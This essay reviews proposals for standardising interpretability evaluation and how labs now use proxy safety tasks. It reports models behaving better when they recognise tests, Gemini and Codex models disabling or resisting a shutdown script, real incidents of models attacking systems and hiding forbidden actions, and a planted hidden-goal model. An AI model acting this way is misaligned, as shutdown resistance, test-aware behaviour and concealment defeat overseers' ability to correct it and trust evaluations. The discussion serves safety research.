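*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes three standards that interpretability should meet before people use it to evaluate models. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in repeated runs and under slightly different conditions, and predictive if it states in advance what the model will do in new situations.

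Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, and none met all three standards. One family, concept bottleneck models, bases its predictions on concepts that experts have chosen, such as visible signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. A doctor can change the prediction by correcting a wrong concept.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
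| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

SAEs did badly on reproducibility partly because the features they find depend on their training text. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

The table's ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. The standards apply most naturally to individual claims, but the table rates whole families of methods. For example, attention gets a "no" for falsifiability, even though Jain and Wallace tested the claim that attention weights explain predictions and argued that it was false. Fazl Barez worked on both this paper and Lan and colleagues' call for auditing, so the two aren't independent.

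Lee and colleagues illustrate why the third standard matters with a hypothetical translation model whose training data contains only male doctors, and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male", and every sentence in the data fits both interpretations. If it represents "doctor", the model is assuming gender from a person's job. Repeating the analysis on similar sentences would give the same ambiguous result. Only new cases, such as a female doctor, could distinguish the two interpretations. The shuffle networks posed the same problem, since much of the evidence fitted both explanations.

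### What a safety decision needs

Suppose a lab wants to use an interpretability method to detect when a model is planning something harmful. Before relying on the detector, the lab needs to know how often it misses harmful cases and how often it raises false alarms. The lab needs these error rates for the model it will deploy, at the alarm threshold it will use, and on cases like those it expects to encounter.

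Interpretability papers report many other quantities, such as a circuit's recovery score, an SAE's reconstruction score or the accuracy of a feature's description. No formula converts any of these into a rate of missed cases, so a detector with a better reconstruction score might miss more harmful plans.

Even two detectors with the same AUC (here, the chance that a harmful case scores above a harmless one) can be very different in practice. Here are two invented examples:

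| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| How it scores harmful cases | 96% above every harmless case, the other 4% at random | All above 98% of harmless cases and below the other 2% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmful cases caught with 1% false alarms | About 96% | None |

A lab that can afford to investigate only 1 percent of harmless cases should choose A, but the AUC gives it no reason to.

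The lab also needs enough test cases. If a detector catches all $n$ harmful cases in a test, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 100 cases has no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases, again with no misses.

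Fragmentation could prevent a lab from combining test results from different teams. If 30 teams each tested the same detector on a different set of 100 cases and it missed none, combining their results would lower the upper limit on its miss rate from 3 percent to 0.1 percent. But they could combine them only if they used the same threshold and definition of a miss, and drew their cases from the same kind of situation. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those in deployment, which a shared metric doesn't guarantee.

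The compact proofs for the shuffle networks come closer to what a safety decision needs, because they guarantee a minimum accuracy over every possible input. But nobody can list every input that a language model might receive, and the proofs work for only about half of the networks even on this small task.

Lan and colleagues argue that hospitals, makers of autonomous systems and other organisations underuse interpretability because they can't certify its findings. This is plausible, but their main example is the shuffle dispute, which doesn't show that any organisation turned down a useful result. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. They also say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. If they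 aren't, better agreement on metrics would reveal the problem but wouldn't improve the methods.

A shared metric can also waste time, as Google DeepMind's SAE team found when it spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores.

### A useful result without a shared metric

Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best example of safety research that went ahead without common metrics. Before releasing a model, developers test its behaviour in staged situations, for instance by giving it a chance to do something harmful. A model that recognises the test may behave well only because it is being tested, so its good record may not carry over to real use.

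Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested, then steered the model away from them during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 percent to about 8 percent. This suggests that the original rate was 0 percent partly because the model recognised the tests. That is important to know before a release and hard to learn from the unmodified model's behaviour.

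The researchers compared the share of tests in which one model misbehaved with and without steering, so they didn't need a standard interpretability metric. It didn't matter whether another lab's method would have found a better direction, or how well anyone's SAE reconstructed the activations.

Lan and colleagues consider the objection that practical success is all the evidence researchers need. They reply that someone still has to define successful steering, and that a test may not represent real use. In this case, the behavioural tests defined success. Steering can also disrupt a model in unintended ways, so researchers need to check that equally strong changes in random directions don't have the same effect.

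The 8 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use either. The steering may have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate could be higher with none left. Researchers would need a validated measure of the remaining awareness to find out. If another lab reported 3 percent for its own model, they would also need to know whether both labs had used comparable tests and removed a similar share of the awareness. Otherwise, the lower figure could mean that the second model was safer or that the second lab's steering was weaker.

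## Should the field adopt standard metrics?

Three proposals from 2026 would standardise how researchers evaluate interpretability methods: a form for documenting new metrics, a set of tests to run on every method, and an online platform for checking published claims. None would establish a single metric for everyone. Machine translation researchers did settle on one metric, with mixed results. Meanwhile, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now choose much of their work by how far it helps with AI safety.

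### A form for each new metric

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed the Evaluation Card, a twelve-field form that anyone introducing an XAI metric would fill in and attach to the paper. They modelled it on model cards and datasheets, which many developers use to describe AI models and data sets.

Some fields are simple, such as the property the metric targets, the kinds of model and data it suits, and a link to the code. In others, authors criticise their own work. Under "known failure cases", they list conditions in which the metric is misleading. Under "gaming risk", they explain how a method could score well without improving the quality the metric is supposed to measure. Authors who mark a field as not applicable have to say why.

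Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a card for Deletion AUC, which deletes the most important parts of an input step by step and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence. Researchers often pair this metric with Insertion AUC, which starts from a blank input and adds the important parts first. The card's most useful entry may be the one on what to do when the two conflict, which most papers leave readers to work out. They recommend trusting deletion when the aim is to find features that the model can't do without, as in some safety audits.

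The example also shows gaps in the form. The card doesn't specify what should replace deleted pixels, so two researchers could follow it and get different scores unless both ran the linked code unchanged.

The form also has no field for whether a high or a low score is good. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on a full image and 0.1 on a blank one. If an explanation ranks the important half of the image first, removing that half might lower confidence to 0.2, and joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of 0.35 under the curve. If it ranks the unimportant half first, removing that half might lower confidence only to 0.8, which gives an area of 0.65. The better explanation has the lower score, yet the card describes a method that games the metric as achieving a "high" score. Gipiškis and Kurasova presumably mean a good score, but a standard form should remove this ambiguity.

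Gipiškis and Kurasova would rely on conferences to enforce use of the card. Workshops could try it first, because they are small and give feedback quickly. Larger conferences could then add it to the reproducibility checklists that authors already complete, and reviewers could check whether the answers are detailed enough. Making the card compulsory would probably work best, but Gipiškis and Kurasova hope people will start using it voluntarily. A language model could save time by drafting the factual fields, leaving the judgements to the authors.

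Those judgements are the weakest part of the proposal. Authors have little reason to advertise how to cheat on their own metric, and they often won't know how. Hooker and colleagues published the remove-and-retrain benchmark in 2018. Five years later, Song and colleagues proved that the benchmark could give a faithful explanation the worst possible score. A card written in 2018 would have omitted this flaw, and readers might have trusted the metric more because it had a card.

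Researchers could also ignore the card, as they have ignored many metrics. Gipiškis and Kurasova accept that even a well-designed form can fail for this reason, so they keep the card easy to fill in. Because it doesn't require any particular metric, it can't force researchers to adopt a bad one or reuse a good one. It also applies only to papers that introduce a metric. Someone who reports comprehensiveness with a new deletion percentage may not consider that a new metric, and so may not fill in a card.

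### Five dimensions and fifteen formulas

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues go further and recommend what to measure. They want researchers to evaluate every mechanistic method on five dimensions, and they give three example formulas for each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | One of the example metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the real effects of changing components | Correlation between the scores and the effects |
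| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for | Share of inputs on which changing them has a large enough effect |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that shouldn't matter | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Share of performance lost when they are ablated |
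| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

The protocol has five steps. A researcher specifies the model and the behaviour, chooses baselines such as random directions or single neurons, and runs the method with several seeds and settings. The researcher then calculates metrics for all five dimensions and reports all the results, including the failures. This would make cherry-picking harder, because an author whose method had an impressive faithfulness score but a poor stability score would have to publish both.

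But two teams could follow the protocol and still get results that nobody can compare. For example, specificity measures how far an intervention on a set of components $S$ affects the target behaviour $B$ and nothing else:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B' \in \mathcal{B}} |s(S,B')|}$$

Here $s(S,B)$ is the average effect on the target, and the sum covers the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose the effect is 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each control. With two controls, specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With ten, it is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, although the components haven't changed. The protocol lets the researcher choose the controls.

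Another formula gives researchers a reason to do less testing. It measures sensitivity to settings as the gap between the best and worst results, divided by the average, so low values are good. A team that tries three settings and gets 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 has a sensitivity of 0.13. If it tries a fourth and gets 0.55, the sensitivity rises to 0.36. Testing more settings can widen the gap but never narrow it, so teams that test more will tend to look worse.

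Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas aren't the only correct ones and that a method that does well on one task may do badly on another. They also acknowledge that running all the tests may take too many resources in large studies, that the human studies are slow, expensive and subjective, and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. The last problem matters because they estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, and a safety team can't use the protocol to decide whether 60 percent is enough.

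They argue that several measurements still provide more reliable evidence than one arbitrary metric, and that the framework is a starting point. This is a better argument for testing several properties, which it supports well, than for using these particular formulas. The framework may even lead to more metrics. Barez and colleagues point out that "loss recovered", the usual score for a reconstruction, can take any value. They suggest developing a version with fixed limits, as a paper Barez co-wrote did for the circuit recovery score.

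The protocol also doesn't specify who would enforce it. Without a conference or funder requiring all five dimensions, researchers would probably measure the easy ones and skip the human studies.

### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues think it is too soon to write the rules, so they propose developing them through a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results at any time after a paper appears. Much of this material already exists in forum comments, chat servers and social media threads, but it is hard to find and the owners can delete it.

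Researchers could also use the platform to propose guidelines on pages that anyone can edit and debate, much as on Wikipedia, with links to the experiments that support each side. They could also record which claims depend on which others, so that if someone refuted an assumption, everyone following a claim that relied on it would get a warning.

A hypothetical audit shows what a guideline might achieve. Doctors use a language model to label short patient descriptions as urgent or not, and a study claims to have found the components that recognise heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's main results, but notice that it measured only the probability of the word "urgent", without comparing it to the probability of the other label.

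Patching a component can make a model more likely to give a label of some kind, but slightly less likely to choose the right one when it does. With invented numbers, a patch might raise the probability of "urgent", the right label, from 0.10 to 0.30 and the probability of "non-urgent" from 0.10 to 0.35, while other words become less likely. The rise in "urgent" alone would look like strong evidence, but the log of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities would fall from 0 to −0.15. In Lan and colleagues' example, the auditors reject the study's conclusion until someone repeats the study with a better metric.

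Lan and colleagues respond to the worry that standards will restrict research by proposing that guidelines set only minimum requirements and that the community remove any it can't justify. They don't want anyone to treat a completed checklist as proof that a study is correct. They also address the possible objection that the field is too young for standards. They don't want to impose a finished set of rules now, but they argue that waiting would leave a larger and messier literature to organise.

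They also respond to the objection that methods change too quickly, arguing that general techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last, just as good programming habits have outlasted many programming tools. That is probably true of general advice such as "compare your result with a random baseline". But comparing scores between papers requires agreeing on details such as which prompts to use and what to replace activations with, and these details are the most likely to go out of date. Guidelines general enough to last may therefore do little to make scores comparable.

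The platform's biggest problem is that it has no users, as Lan and colleagues admit. They hope to attract some by letting people build a public record of their reviews and replications, like a programmer's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub. This would help only if employers valued that record. Lan and colleagues also haven't settled who would run the guidelines, how anyone would enforce them, or how to check claims about the largest models, for which exhaustive tests cost too much.

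Barez and colleagues describe the call for a platform as largely conceptual so far. This assessment comes partly from people who made the call, since Barez, Michael Lan and Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer worked on both papers.

### One metric for a whole field

Unlike interpretability, machine translation has a standard metric. BLEU, which dates from 2002, compares a machine's translation with a human one by counting the words and short phrases they share. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Nearly all reported BLEU, and about three quarters used no other automatic metric, even though researchers proposed at least 108 metrics over the same period that they said were better.

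BLEU's dominance in machine translation didn't stop people inventing new metrics. Most of these went unused, even though many probably improved on BLEU, which penalises correct translations that share few words with the reference.

A shared metric didn't guarantee comparable results either. Marie and colleagues found that authors often copied BLEU scores from earlier papers without checking that the data and scoring procedure were the same. The score depends on details such as how the software splits a sentence into words. A tool called SacreBLEU, released in 2018, standardizes these details and prints the settings next to the score, but many researchers were slow to adopt it.

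Since then, machine translation researchers have begun to move from BLEU to newer metrics such as COMET, which use neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations. The 2022 results paper from an annual competition between metrics had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title.

Machine translation researchers can judge a metric with some confidence because people who know both languages can read a translation and judge it. A competition in that field ranks metrics by how well they agree with those judgements. Nobody can judge the faithfulness of an explanation just by reading it, so interpretability researchers would find it harder to show that a standard metric was bad and to agree on a successor. That is a reason to be more cautious about choosing a single metric than machine translation researchers were.

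### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team chose a different kind of test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

Under the new approach, a project begins with a long-term goal, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. Since that goal concerns future models, the team picks a proxy task it can measure on current ones. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new methods only if these fail. Projects driven by curiosity can start without a task, but the researchers must find one within a fixed period, often about two weeks, or consider stopping.

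One of the team's cases shows how few interpretability tools this can involve. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

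Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation for Gemini doesn't cover every model. Palisade could find this out because the test required only a prompt and a count of how often the model complied, with no features to match or activations to replace.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

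One reason is that developers may be losing their simplest way to monitor models, which is reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey also points to real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to find out what the model was "thinking".

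Such work is useful, but it can't always test a method. When a model misbehaves in the real world, nobody has the correct explanation to compare with the investigators' answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the flaw themselves. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a similar test at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training objective was accurate reconstruction, but they also tested whether the method helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents using it did better than agents using the baseline methods.

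This kind of test can compare tools that produce different kinds of explanations, such as sentences and SAE features, because it measures whether each tool helps an agent find the planted problem.

### Criticism of the new strategies

Some researchers think focusing on useful results will hold back scientific understanding. In a discussion of DeepMind's announcement, one critic argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how people would use their theories. A colleague of the team replied that most progress comes from smaller steps.

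The team concedes that the critic may be right about discoveries, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. But they think there is already too much of it compared with practical work, because researchers enjoy it. They add that a proxy task can test understanding. Someone who thinks a feature represents a concept can predict what changing the feature will do, and then check.

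Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives another reason to question the labs' move away from full understanding. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers were too quick to conclude that networks mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the older image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a model with a better architecture and the same size and training data. If this holds for language models, as Cammarata believes, the labs changed course just as full understanding was becoming more realistic. But the essay calls this a working hypothesis, and counting "easily interpretable" neurons requires a metric, with the usual problems.

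Both labs still support basic research. Anthropic's team studies how models think and how they generalise from their training, and DeepMind's team wants full reverse-engineering to remain one approach among several. The labs also use tasks somewhat differently. According to DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research.

A more serious worry is that proxy tasks could multiply as metrics did, making results harder to compare. DeepMind's team advises researchers to choose a task for each project, and lets those doing exploratory work choose one after they have found something. Researchers can then pick a task that makes their results look good, just as they can pick a favorable metric from a long list.

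Tasks can also have loopholes. The team's own example is a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test and miss every serious deception. In the hidden-goal experiment, the investigators had access to training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of them could succeed with little more than a clever text search. (Agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool could sometimes find the problem without the training data, which makes their result more convincing.)

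DeepMind's team recommends constantly looking for such loopholes and replacing a task when it no longer reflects the real goal. That is sensible, but each replacement makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Repairing a metric causes the same problem.

### Checking another group's result

Suppose one group reports that its circuit recovers 75 percent of a behaviour, and a second group wants to check that figure and then find a better circuit. The proposals would help the second group in different ways.

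An Evaluation Card would list the metric's known faults and where to find the code, but not which prompts and replacement activations the first group had used. The five-dimension protocol would show whether the circuit was stable and specific, but the second group could compare its own scores only if it used the same controls, seeds and thresholds. On Lan and colleagues' platform, the second group might find that someone had already tried and failed to reproduce the circuit, if that person had posted the result.

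A compulsory metric with fixed software would make the two groups' scores comparable immediately, even if the metric was poor. A safety task could also make them comparable if the first group released the task, the scoring rules and the model. The task would make it easier to see why the scores mattered, but if it could be solved without the circuit, it wouldn't show whether the circuit was right.

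The second group most needs the first group's prompts, its code and the model's raw outputs for every prompt. It could then recalculate the 75 percent, try another way of averaging, or apply a metric invented after the first paper came out. Lan and colleagues ask for something close to this in an appendix. They want papers to report the interventions, thresholds, data sets and code in a structured form, so that an auditor can recalculate the statistics. One of the precedents they cite, the MIAME standard for experiments on gene activity, specifies what biologists must report so that others can interpret and reproduce their work.

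Researchers could adopt such a rule without agreeing on the best metric or waiting for a new platform. Conferences could enforce it through the checklists that Gipiškis and Kurasova want to use for their card. The rule would help researchers check results more than build on them, because a later group would still need to run at least one test with the original settings to show that it had made progress.

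If the second group suspects that the prompts were hand-picked, or wants to try a different ablation, it needs the model as well as the raw outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models, so other groups can test the method on those models. They can't repeat the investigations of Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters.
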